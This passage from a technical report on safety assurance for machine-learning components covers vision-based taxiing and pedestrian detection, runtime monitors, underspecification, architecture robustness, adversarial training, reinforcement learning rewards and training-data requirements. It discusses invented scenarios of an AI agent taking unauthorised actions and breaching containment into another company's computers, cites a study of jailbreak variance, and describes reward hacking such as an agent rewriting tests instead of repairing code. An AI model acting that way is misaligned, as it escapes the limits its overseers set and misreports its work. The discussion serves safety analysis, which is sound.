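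Even in constant bright light, the worst-case probability depends on where the aircraft starts, rising from 0.030 to 0.215 if it is likely to start on the far right. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) likewise compares a camera-based taxiing system with an ideal version, and finds that the vision module causes more violations near the edges of the runway.

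Watson and colleagues found that the surroundings had an equally strong effect on a simulated model racing car. Its worst-case failure probability was 0.069 on a circuit with four right turns and 0.338 on a circuit with four left turns. They suggest that a designer might accept the car for clockwise circuits and rework it before using it on anticlockwise ones. This is a requirement on where the system may operate, and nobody could have derived it from the network's overall accuracy.

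Their method also gives a bound for long journeys when nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance. If every stretch has a failure probability of at most $\epsilon$ from a certain set of starting conditions, and an aircraft that completes the stretch is still within that set, then the failure probability over $k$ stretches is at most

$$1 - (1-\epsilon)^k$$

With a hypothetical $\epsilon$ of 1 percent, the bound for 50 stretches is about 40 percent. The true value doesn't exceed the bound but can be much lower, since the bound assumes the worst case for every stretch.

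### Searching a simulator for violations

The Markov chain needs a small number of states and a labelled dataset for each condition. When engineers do not know which conditions matter, they can search for them in a simulator. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) propose REAL, a framework that uses failures found this way to revise a system's requirements. They tried it on a simulated car with a learned pedestrian detector and a conventional braking controller.

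A formal grammar lists the permitted combinations of pedestrian, surroundings and behaviour. A search program generates scenarios from this grammar, runs them in the driving simulator CARLA and favours those that lead to collisions, late braking or unnecessary braking. Engineers then discard failures outside the intended conditions of use, such as those in extreme fog. The remaining failures show that the model, the rest of the system or the requirement has to change.

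The detector consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes, while it recognised adults fairly reliably. Bright clothing sometimes delayed braking, and moderate fog made detection worse for everyone. Bennaceur and colleagues then tried several remedies:

- A larger version of the detector raised the mean average precision from 0.47 to 0.55 but did not prevent violations at short distances.
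- Further training on 1,000 labelled images of children reduced collisions in the scenarios that had failed from 100 percent to zero in normal weather. A smaller attempt with 50 examples made almost no difference.
- A fail-safe made the car begin to brake at a detection confidence of 30 percent and brake fully above 85 percent. It reduced collisions with children from 100 percent to 8 percent, or 2 of 25 runs, with no change to the detector.

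They attribute the failure of the larger detector to its processing time, which rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds per image. This explanation is hard to accept on its own, because a car at 50 km/h travels only about two centimetres in the additional 1.6 milliseconds. Unless the delay grew elsewhere in the system, the larger detector may have remained too uncertain about small or nearby pedestrians. Whatever the cause, the car did not stop in time, even though the larger detector scored 17 percent better on the standard measure.

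The fail-safe is the clearest case of a system becoming safer without a change to its model. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because two collisions in 25 runs are compatible with a true collision rate between about 1 and 26 percent. Braking at low confidence should also make unnecessary braking more common, as happened when Bennaceur and colleagues adjusted the detector's own thresholds.

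A search of this kind deliberately looks for bad cases, so the 100 percent collision rate applies to the chosen scenarios and is little guide to how often a car would hit a child in traffic. The search can also find only failures that the grammar can express. Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim to find every failure, and they name a falling pedestrian and a dog on the road as cases that would require a larger grammar. Their study had one learned component and no outside stakeholders, and they did not compare REAL with another approach. Engineers could combine the two methods by searching a simulator for dangerous conditions such as fog, then collecting enough data in those conditions for a probabilistic model of the loop.

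### Forecasting violations during operation

Even a thorough analysis before use will miss some conditions, so engineers may add a monitor that warns of danger while the system runs. The guard on TaxiNet warns of probable errors by the network. Sharifi and colleagues argue that a monitor should warn of probable safety violations instead, since many errors are harmless in context.

Their monitor forecasts a safety metric three seconds ahead. For a taxiing aircraft that must stay within five metres of the centreline, the metric is

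$$y_t = |\text{distance from the centreline at time } t| - 5\ \text{m}$$

so a value of zero or more is a violation. The monitor receives the recent outputs of the learned component, the recent values of the metric, and facts about the surroundings such as cloud cover. It needs no access to the inside of the network, which matters to a manufacturer who buys the component from a supplier. But it does need to know the aircraft's actual distance from the line, in this case from GPS, so it depends on a second source of position data.

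The monitor predicts a range of possible values. It can warn when the middle of the range reaches zero or, more cautiously, when the 99.5th percentile does. Sharifi and colleagues tested four forecasting networks on simulated taxiing and driving, and the following results are for the most accurate one. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of its warnings that were correct.

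| Violation | Recall and precision, middle forecast | Recall and precision, cautious forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft too far from the centreline | 98.5%, 99.3% | 100.0%, 92.4% |
| Aircraft pointing too far off course | 61.8%, 80.4% | 93.2%, 30.8% |
| Car too far from the middle of its lane | 62.7%, 88.0% | 98.5%, 60.5% |

The recall of 100 percent is rounded, since the monitor missed about 17 violations on average out of roughly 49,000. For the aircraft's heading, the cautious forecast gave more than two false warnings for every correct one. Sharifi and colleagues regard false alarms as an inconvenience, such as a needless stop that delays a flight. This seems fair for a taxiing aircraft, but less so for a car, where unnecessary braking can cause harm.

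The proportion of false warnings would probably be much higher in normal service, where violations are rarer than in the simulated taxiing data. Suppose, with invented figures, that a monitor catches 98 percent of violations and wrongly warns in 1 percent of safe periods, and that one period in 10,000 ends in a violation. About 99 of every 100 warnings would then be false, and crews would soon stop reacting to them. The three-second forecast allows for the minimum time a person needs to take over, and that time passes while the crew ignores the warning.

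The monitor is also a learned model, so engineers need evidence of its failure rate, especially in the unusual conditions where the main network is most likely to fail.

### Whether safety can be a property of a model

In each of these cases, the danger changed while the model stayed the same. Zhao concludes that safety is a property of systems and calls it misleading to look for safety in the model alone, since a safe system also relies on redundancy, fail-safes, human oversight and regulation. The full argument runs as follows:

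1. A system is safe if the risk of harm from its use is acceptably low.
2. Whether a model's output leads to harm depends on things outside the model, including the other components, the surroundings and the people involved.
3. The same model can therefore be part of a safe system and of an unsafe one.
4. A property of the model itself would have to be the same in both.
5. Safety is therefore not a property of the model.

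Good evidence supports the second and third premises. The same network guided an aircraft fairly well in daylight but badly in the dark, and the same pedestrian detector became much less dangerous once the car braked earlier.

The argument extends to language models, where the user is part of the setting. Suppose someone asks which valves to close in order to shut down a cooling pump. The answer would help a technician do maintenance or a saboteur cause an accident. Both may ask in identical words, so training cannot teach the model to distinguish them by the words alone. The plant operator can tell who is asking by checking who has logged in and whether they have a work order.

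The fourth premise needs more care because a model can have stable properties that make harm more likely in many systems, even if none of them amounts to safety. Petrol, similarly, is flammable wherever it is stored, although whether it starts a fire depends on how it is stored. The conclusion therefore rules out certifying a model as safe without regard to its use. It does not show that developers should leave all protection to the surrounding system, which is a further claim about where protection works best.

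### What a general-purpose model brings to every use

That further claim is weakest for general-purpose models, which thousands of companies build into different products. Defenders of safety work on the model itself can point to two kinds of property that it brings to every product: dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and dispositions, such as a tendency to use unauthorised means when the permitted ones fail. The developer of a braking system can analyse the one car that will contain the detector, but the developer of a general-purpose model does not know most of the systems that will contain it, some of which will be poorly protected.

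Suppose, with invented figures, that a model attempts an unauthorised action in one task out of 10,000, and that 1,000 companies each give it 100,000 tasks a year. Each company faces about ten attempts a year. The safeguards fail to stop one attempt in a thousand at 950 of the companies, and half of the attempts at the other 50. This gives about 260 unauthorised actions a year, 250 of them at the 50 badly protected companies.

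If the developer halves the rate of attempts, the total falls to about 130. Bringing 25 of the badly protected companies up to the standard of the rest reduces it to about 135. The second remedy requires 25 companies to recognise that they have a problem, while the first requires only one developer to act.

The example also partly reconciles the two positions. A model's total risk, like a failure rate, becomes definite once someone states the conditions of use, here which systems will use the model and how often. Calculating that risk requires facts about the systems, as critics of model safety maintain, but the result still depends on the model, as its defenders reply.

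The defenders still face two difficulties. First, a disposition may be less stable than a capability. TaxiNet's error rate rose fivefold when the light changed, and a language model's rate of unauthorised actions may change just as much with its instructions, its tools or the length of the task. A rate measured in one test setting therefore cannot be assumed to hold in all uses. Second, a capability that helps attackers often helps the people protecting a system too, so removing it from the model takes it away from both.

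### Separating the model's part from the containment's

Containment is the set of barriers that confine a software agent to what it may reach, such as a network without a connection to the outside. Suppose a developer tests how well an agent can break into a practice server, and the agent gets into another company's computers instead. The model contributed both the skill and the step beyond the assigned target, while the containment left a connection open and perhaps failed to raise an alarm. Investigators can separate these contributions by changing one at a time and repeating the test many times on a replica, so that no outside computer is at risk. The following results are invented.

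| | Connection blocked | Connection open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker model | 0 breaches in 1,000 runs | 2 breaches in 1,000 runs |
| Stronger model | 1 breach in 1,000 runs | 300 breaches in 1,000 runs |

Blocking the connection would have prevented 299 of the 300 breaches, and using the weaker model would have prevented 298. These numbers add up to almost twice the total because nearly all the breaches required both the open connection and the stronger model, so it makes no sense to attribute one share to the model and the rest to the containment.

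Investigators can still check whether the agent knew that the other company's computers were out of bounds. If its instructions never mentioned a limit, part of the fault lies in how the developer wrote the task. If the agent recorded that the target was forbidden and continued anyway, the same disposition may appear in products unrelated to the test. Investigators can also check whether the connection was open by mistake or the agent found a flaw that let it through.

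If the agent found the flaw, the strength of the containment depends on the model inside it. The calculation for the 1,000 companies is then unreliable, because it multiplied the rate of attempts by a fixed chance of success. A more capable model may succeed far more often than its predecessor without making more attempts. In the table, the open connection looked almost harmless when the developer tested only the weaker model. A developer who replaces the model therefore has to test the containment again, even if the containment hasn't changed.

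## How architecture and learning method affect requirements

When developers replace a model, they may change its architecture, its learning method or both. Engineers would like to know in advance how the change will affect which requirements the system can meet. Researchers have measured parts of this connection, mostly how the training recipe affects the model's errors.

### From causes to failures

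*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) divides the path from a design choice to a failure into stages. Causes such as gaps in the training data or an unsuitable architecture produce insufficiencies, which are lasting weaknesses in the model such as poor generalisation. Certain inputs, called triggering conditions, turn an insufficiency into an error, meaning a wrong output. The error becomes a failure if post-processing does not compensate for it and the component can then act unsafely.

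For example, a sign detector trained on few images taken at dusk may recognise signs poorly in low light. This insufficiency stays hidden until an aircraft taxis at dusk. The network then misses the sign in some images, and if it does so in seven of the twelve, the component fails.

The effect of a design choice therefore depends on what the later stages catch. If $e_k$ is the rate of one type of error and $c_k$ is the share of those errors that safeguards catch, a simplified version of Burton's reasoning gives

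$$\text{failure rate} = \sum_k e_k\,(1-c_k)$$

A hypothetical pedestrian detector reports non-existent pedestrians in 5 percent of scenes, and plausibility checks catch 90 percent of these errors. It also misses real pedestrians in 1 percent of scenes, and nothing catches those errors. A new architecture that halved the false reports would lower the system's failure rate by 0.25 percentage points. Halving the misses instead would lower it by 0.5 points, even though this would remove only a fifth as many errors.

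Burton measures none of these links and calls for empirical studies of them. Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated the link from errors to failures for a taxiing aircraft. Bennaceur and colleagues traced the effects of design changes through to collisions, but only in a simulator and for one type of detector. Most research on architecture and learning methods examines the model's errors but not the insufficiency behind them or the failures that result.

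### Underspecification

The same training procedure can produce models that behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Such a procedure does not favour the models that will also do well in use.

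In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices, such as the network's initial parameters. The researchers also took a larger classifier called BiT, already trained on a much bigger collection, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrower task) 30 times. They tested all 80 networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on heavily altered versions, and on ObjectNet, a collection of familiar kinds of object shown in varied settings. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

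| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The 50 ResNets score almost the same on ordinary images, but their scores vary more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst copies would be about half a point apart on ordinary images and 11 points apart on pixelated ones. Sampling error cannot explain this, because it is only about 0.2 points with 50,000 images. The spread is much smaller for brightness and ObjectNet, so the seed matters far more in some conditions than in others.

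D'Amour and colleagues found no correlation clearly different from zero between a copy's accuracy on ordinary images and its accuracy on altered ones, or between its accuracy on one type of alteration and on another. A developer who picked the copy that was most accurate on pixelated images would have little reason to expect it to do well on blurred ones.

With underspecification, one model may have a fault that another model trained the same way on the same data does not, so developers learn little about one by testing the other. A flaw in the data, by contrast, tends to affect every model trained on them. For example, if doctors have drawn ink marks around suspicious spots in a set of skin photographs, any network trained on those photographs will tend to rely on the ink.

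### What later experiments found

Research in 2025 and 2026 has confirmed the effect in speech and language models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition model on 460 hours of audiobook recordings with six random seeds. The resulting models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The model with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice.

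They also compared the effect of the seed with that of a design choice, how strongly the model compresses the audio. The seed accounted for 85 percent of the variation in their main measure of unequal error rates between ethnic groups, and compression for 8 percent. But compression accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in the gaps between genders and between age groups. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the influence of the seed but did not remove it.

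The seed also affects security. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 language models the same safety training. They attributed 49 percent of the variance in its failure rate to the pretraining data, 32 percent to the pretraining run and 19 percent to the order of the later training examples, all with wide uncertainty intervals.

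Yang and Park (2026) went further and isolated a cause in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They trained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements identified each city only by a code, not by its coordinates. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network to calculate angles between lines joining four cities, using only examples in which all four lay in the Americas or all four lay elsewhere. On new examples of this kind, the median accuracy was 0.89. On examples that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although the networks' final pretraining losses were all within 5 percent of each other.

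The difference came from the internal map of the cities that each network had formed. When Yang and Park supplied the true coordinates in a separate version of the experiment, accuracy on mixed examples rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Supplying wrong coordinates did not help. Training two poor networks to copy a good network's internal map raised their accuracy to 0.28 and 0.27, while training them to imitate the good network's outputs left their accuracy at about 0.07. In Burton's terms, the faulty map is an insufficiency, and the experiment directly measures its effect on errors. The task is artificial, but copying internal representations also improved generalisation in two language models with 160 million and 410 million parameters.

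Other evidence suggests that training is usually stable. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) examined 50 pretraining runs of language models and found highly consistent training dynamics, with a few outliers. This is compatible with the other results if seeds matter mainly after fine-tuning or in unfamiliar conditions.

### Requirements on the training recipe

A requirement to use a certain architecture, dataset and training program does not fix the behaviour of the resulting model. Two sign detectors that meet this requirement could each miss 10 percent of signs in the test images, but when the camera lens is dirty, one could miss 20 percent and the other 30 percent. By the binomial formula, the component with the first detector would then fail to confirm 0.4 percent of signs and the component with the second 3.9 percent, although an approval of the architecture,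 dataset and training program would cover both.

A safety requirement has to apply to the specific network installed in the aircraft, and engineers have to test that network in each condition that matters. Developers can train several copies and choose the best, as long as they keep data for the final test that they haven't used to train the copies or choose between them.

A manufacturer that retrains every month might still want assurance about the training recipe itself. It could require that at least 95 percent of the networks the recipe produces pass all the tests. To show this with 95 percent confidence, it would have to train 59 networks with different seeds, and all of them would have to pass.

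### Convolutional networks and transformers

Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across a whole image. Vision transformers divide the image into patches and use self-attention to calculate how each patch relates to the others. Early studies reported that transformers were much more robust than convolutional networks.

*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) found that these comparisons had been unfair. Earlier studies typically compared a ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, to a transformer with 86 million, and the two models also differed in training data, length of training and augmentation (random alterations to the training images). Bai and colleagues instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, and trained both to an ordinary accuracy of about 77 percent. They then gave ResNet-50 some of the features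 that DeiT-S normally has.

| Accuracy under attack | ResNet-50, usual version | ResNet-50, modified | DeiT-S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Textured patches on the image | 19.7% | 52.4% | 47.7% |
| Small pixel changes, after adversarial training | 26.4% | 35.5% | 35.5% |

For the patches, the modification was stronger augmentation. For the pixel changes, it was a smoother activation function, the simple formula each unit applies to its input. Bai and colleagues describe both as parts of the transformer's training recipe, but an activation function is part of the architecture, so the second result shows that a small architectural detail can matter more than the choice between the two families.

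The transformer kept its lead on unusual and corrupted photographs, which Bai and colleagues attribute mainly to self-attention. Another controlled comparison, *RobustART* (2021), found nearly the opposite, that transformers were more robust to adversarial changes and less robust to natural ones. *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that transformers beat ResNet-50 even with the same training recipe. According to *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022), a redesigned ResNet can match or surpass a transformer of similar size. An engineer cannot derive a requirement such as "use a transformer" from these results.

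Chance differences between seeds make such comparisons harder still. When researchers train one network of each architecture, the standard error of the difference between their scores is given by

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{s^2}{n} + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2$$

where $n$ is the number of test images, $s^2$ is the variance of the difference between the two scores on a single image, and $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the standard deviations between seeds. A larger test set shrinks only the first term. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, used this approach in a simulation of medical imaging. With a standard deviation of one percentage point between seeds, one model had to lead by more than three points before they could be confident that it was better.

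The pixelated images in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment would require a larger lead, because with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, two copies of the same ResNet-50 could differ by six points.

### What architecture settles by construction

Some properties of a network hold for every setting of its parameters, so no seed or dataset can change them. Engineers can guarantee these properties by specifying the architecture.

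The sign detector has no memory. It calculates its output from the current image alone, so engineers can check its answers image by image. An agent that keeps a record of its conversation may respond differently to the same request depending on what came before. Its tests therefore have to cover whole sequences of requests, and there are far more of these than single requests.

Architecture can also limit the range of outputs. A suitable final layer can keep a steering command within ten degrees of straight ahead, whatever the network has learned. This prevents a sharp turn but not a turn in the wrong direction, which can be just as dangerous on a narrow taxiway.

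Timing depends on both the architecture and the hardware. A fixed network that receives images of a fixed size usually performs the same number of operations on each one. Engineers can then check that the onboard computer always finishes before the sign detector's next image arrives a tenth of a second later. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so longer answers take longer. At an assumed 20 milliseconds per token, 50 tokens take one second and 2,000 tokens take 40 seconds. Developers can cap the length, but the system then needs a safe way to handle an unfinished answer.

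Whether formal verification is feasible depends heavily on the model's size. When a verifier splits a problem into cases, each level of splitting can double the number of cases, so twenty levels can produce about a million and forty about a trillion. The National Academies consider it infeasible to scale existing methods to provide meaningful guarantees for foundation models, which are large general-purpose models.

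The National Academies note that proofs about even small networks can be intractable if training was only weakly regularised, meaning that it did little to discourage needlessly complicated functions. A requirement for a proof therefore restricts the learning method as well as the architecture. Smith and colleagues suggest that proper testing may favour a simpler model that is easier to assess, provided it still does the job.

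### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training aims to make a network robust to deliberate changes. At each step, the training program looks for a small change to each image that increases the loss, the penalty for wrong answers. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the changed images. In symbols, it seeks

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\epsilon \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\epsilon,\, y)\Big]$$

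where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its label, $\epsilon$ for the change, $S$ for the set of allowed changes and $L$ for the loss. The program cannot try every change, so it uses a quick approximate search.

Bai and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel by up to four brightness levels. Without adversarial training, neither ResNet-50 nor DeiT-S classified any image correctly under attack. Adversarial training raised the standard ResNet-50's accuracy under attack to 26.4 percent but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 76.9 to 66.8 percent. It raised DeiT-S's accuracy under attack to 35.5 percent and lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by about ten percentage points.

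These figures date from 2021, but newer work on provable robustness shows the same conflict. Kaulen's standard CIFAR-10 network for changes of eight levels was 26 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than the one for changes of two levels.

The lost accuracy can violate a safety requirement. ResNet-50's error rate on ordinary images rose from 23.1 to 33.2 percent, a relative increase of 44 percent. If the sign detector's miss rate rose in the same proportion, from 10 to 14.4 percent, the probability of not confirming a sign would increase tenfold to $5.2 \times 10^{-4}$, or 2.6 times the budget, even if misses were independent. The developers would have to compensate for the loss, for example with a second sensor, or meet the security requirement without adversarial training.

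### Reinforcement learning and the reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earn a high total reward. Unlike a detector's answer, a single action often can't be marked right or wrong on its own. For example, whether a left turn is safe may depend on the next ten actions.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the AMLAS method of Hawkins and colleagues to reinforcement learning agents. In the adapted method, AMLAS-RL, the safety requirements for the learned component overlap with those for the whole system, and the overlap depends on how much of the system the component controls.

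In one example, a learned policy completely controls a simulated delivery vehicle. On at least 60 percent of missions, the vehicle must reach its destination before its energy runs out. It must also spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and collide with an obstacle on at most 10 percent of missions. These system requirements apply unchanged to the learned component, and its developers have to express them in the reward. At each step, the vehicle earns a reward in proportion to its progress towards the goal, minus 0.1 if it is in an unsafe zone and minus 10 if it collides.

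Translating the requirements into a reward loses some of them. The penalty for a step in an unsafe zone is 0.1 whether it is the first or the twenty-first, so the reward doesn't reflect the limit of 20 steps. The total penalty for a hundred such steps equals the penalty for one collision, a ratio the requirements don't specify. The vehicle also has to arrive before its energy runs out, but the rewards for progress add up to the distance gained, so a slow journey receives as much reward as a quick one unless the learning method discounts later rewards.

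Imrie and colleagues tested the trained policy on missions with random starting positions and on missions that began close to the obstacle.

| | Requirement | 500 random missions | 250 missions starting near the obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reached the goal in time | at least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Collisions | at most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

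They conclude that the vehicle meets its requirements in general but fails two of them near the obstacle. The evidence on the first requirement is weak in both cases, because the margin of error is about four percentage points for 500 missions and about six for 250. The increase in time spent in unsafe zones is stronger evidence. But an average of 15.5 steps does not show that the vehicle stayed within the limit of 20 on every random mission.

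Developers can also keep a limit separate from the reward by using a constrained Markov decision process. The training program then looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $c_t$ is the cost of a violation and $d$ is the limit. With a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe zone and $d = 20$, the limit enters the training directly. It still applies to the average, so some missions could exceed it.

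An agent may also earn a high reward in a way that its designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Imrie and colleagues imagine a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse and damages its cargo. A software agent that earns its reward by passing tests could rewrite the tests instead of repairing the program. The designers cannot detect either failure from the reward, so they need to measure the outcome itself, such as the state of the cargo. If they then correct the reward and retrain the agent, they need to verify the new policy.

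### Why the effects are hard to predict

Design choices interact, so engineers cannot measure each one's effect separately and add up the results. Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with combinations of three augmentation methods. RandAugment distorts images randomly, MixUp blends two images, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another.

| Augmentation | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under patch attack |
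| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.9% | 19.7% |
| RandAugment | 77.5% | 24.3% |
| MixUp | 75.9% | 31.5% |
| CutMix | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| MixUp and CutMix | 77.1% | 39.8% |
| RandAugment and CutMix | 76.7% | 52.4% |
| All three | 76.4% | 48.6% |

MixUp adds almost 12 points on its own but subtracts more than nine when combined with CutMix. If the separate gains added up, all three methods together would give 65.5 percent instead of 48.6. Training methods also interact with architecture. Adversarial training with strong augmentation from the start gave DeiT-S a robustness of about 4 percent. When Bai and colleagues increased the augmentation gradually, robustness reached about 44 percent.

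Researchers have to train many networks to sort out such interactions. Two architectures, with or without adversarial training, and eight combinations of augmentation make 32 configurations, or 160 training runs with five seeds each. Five seeds may not be enough. Ginjala and colleagues estimate that detecting a given difference in the ratio between the highest and lowest group error rates takes five seeds per configuration for ethnic groups but 94 for accents, which they call "more than anyone will train".

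Repeating the training of a large model even a few times takes a lot of compute. The experiments with three-billion-parameter models in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used about 1.07 trillion tokens of text, too much to repeat every configuration. The researchers trained with three random seeds only for the comparison that mattered most to their conclusions, where the effect kept its direction and approximate size.

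The architecture comparisons also count correctly classified images, not accidents or breaches. To connect a design choice with a system requirement, researchers would have to train several networks for each configuration, put each network into the same system and count the hazards. For the sign alert, engineers can test every candidate network on the same recorded approaches, but each network that steers a car needs its own simulated drives. Few organisations other than the developer of a general-purpose language model can afford to repeat its training.

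## How training data affects requirements

Developers also shape a model by choosing its training data. To decide which data they need, they have to know where the system will operate and how often each condition will occur there. Training data affects security too, because an attacker who can alter it can plant a fault that ordinary tests do not trigger.

### Domain, profile and training distribution

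The operational design domain lists the permitted conditions, the operational profile gives their frequency in use, and the training distribution gives their frequency in the training data. Any one of these can be right while another is wrong.

As an illustration with invented figures, a delivery company fits its vans with a pedestrian detector. The domain includes fog, the vans meet fog on 0.1 percent of their trips, and the training set contains no foggy images. The detector misses 2 percent of pedestrians in clear weather and 40 percent in fog. If the vans pass equally many pedestrians on every trip, the overall miss rate is

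$$0.999 \times 0.02 + 0.001 \times 0.40 = 0.0204$$

The detector is twenty times as likely to miss a pedestrian in fog as in clear weather, even though the domain and the profile are both correct and the overall rate looks almost as good as the clear-weather rate.

Now the company moves the vans to a coast where 10 percent of trips are foggy. The domain still covers these conditions, but the profile is out of date, and the overall miss rate rises to 5.8 percent. If the developers had collected enough foggy images to cut the miss rate in fog to 3 percent, the move would have raised the overall rate only from 2.0 to 2.1 percent. The domain can also be wrong. If it excluded fog, the vans would have to stop in weather that the better detector could handle.

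A van that must stop in fog also has to recognise fog. The National Academies point out that if this check relies on a learned component, that component will make errors too, and the system may then keep operating outside its domain.

The training distribution does not have to match the profile. A set of 100,000 images that matched the vans' original profile would contain only about 100 foggy ones, so the developers have good reason to collect more foggy images. The test set needs more care, because if half of its images were foggy, the original detector would miss 21 percent of pedestrians, ten times its rate in use. Testers can avoid this by measuring each condition separately and weighting the results by the profile.

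### How distribution shift undermines a test result

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the training data and the data that a system encounters in use. The National Academies describe three causes: the system may enter a part of its domain that the training data cover poorly, the training data may come from a simulator that differs from the real world, or cases that were rare in training may become common in use. Learning methods tend to reach a low overall error by accepting more errors on rare cases, so a model for medical images trained at a university hospital may do worse at a hospital that treats mostly veterans or people from rural areas.

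A test error predicts the error in use only if the test data resemble the data in use. Let $q$ be the share of inputs in use that come from conditions missing from the test data, and assume that all other inputs follow the test distribution. Then

$$E_{\text{use}} = (1-q)\,E_{\text{test}} + q\,E_{\text{new}}$$

where $E_{\text{new}}$ is the error rate in the missing conditions. The test provides no information about $E_{\text{new}}$, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

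The sign alert is allowed to fail to confirm at most two signs in ten thousand taxi operations. If more than two in ten thousand operations take place in conditions missing from the test, even a perfect test result cannot show that the alert stays within this limit. More test data from the same conditions would not help, because they would only make the estimate of $E_{\text{test}}$ more precise.

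When models differ a lot, accuracy on the original test set still gives some indication of accuracy on shifted data. In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict which copy of a network would be most accurate on altered images, but BiT beat ResNet-50 on both ordinary photographs and ObjectNet. BiT was larger and had far more training data, so the comparison cannot show how much of its lead came from the data.

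Some shift from the training data is unavoidable for a system that operates in public. The National Academies call such settings open worlds, where new kinds of vehicles or objects appear even within the stated domain. They conclude that the system has to detect when something is new, and that its developers need a permanent process for collecting new data and retraining. A data requirement written before release therefore has to be revised later.

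### Writing a data requirement

Under the AMLAS guidance, developers should specify how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced their data must be. The following table gives a checkable requirement of each kind for a pedestrian detector. The first three extend examples from Hawkins and colleagues, and all the numbers are invented.

| Property | What it concerns | Example requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
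| Relevance | Whether the data match the intended use | Every image comes from a camera mounted 1.2 to 1.5 metres above the road, as on the production car |
| Completeness | Whether the data cover the domain | The set contains at least 2,000 labelled pedestrians in each of four conditions: sunlight, cloud, street lighting, and headlights on unlit roads |
| Accuracy | Whether the labels are correct | Each label marks the part of the pedestrian closest to the road, and at least 990 of 1,000 randomly checked labels lie within 10 cm of the measured position |
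| Balance | How the examples are distributed | Children make up 15 to 25 percent of the labelled pedestrians in each lighting condition |

The balance requirement applies to each lighting condition because a dataset could contain 20 percent children overall but none at night. Hawkins and colleagues give a medical example of poor balance, in which 93.6 percent of the training data for a model that detects acute kidney failure came from men.

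Wrong labels can hide a model's errors as well as cause them. Suppose annotators overlook 1 percent of the pedestrians in a test set, perhaps those in deep shadow, and the detector misses all of these and 5 percent of the rest. The measured miss rate is 5 percent, but the true rate is 5.95 percent. In a study of retinal images cited by Hawkins and colleagues, three specialists first labelled each image by majority vote and later discussed their disagreements until they settled on a label. With the second set of labels, the same model made 30 percent fewer errors.

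The numbers in a data requirement are much harder to justify than to check. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten practitioners and researchers about critical software with learned components, mostly for cars. Six said that requirements on data variety or criteria for completeness were missing. One asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" Another doubted that a good measure of variety exists. Even when images were required to contain a road, the developers wondered what kind of road it should be.

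Developers can estimate how much training data they need to meet a requirement by training on increasing amounts of data and measuring the error each time. For example, suppose a detector misses 8 percent of pedestrians at night after training on 2,000 night images, and each doubling of the night images cuts the miss rate by a quarter. To reach 2 percent, the developers would need about 56,000 night images. This estimate extrapolates over almost five doublings, and the rate of improvement may change over that range. It also applies to only one architecture and one learning method, so the developers would need to repeat the measurements for a new network.

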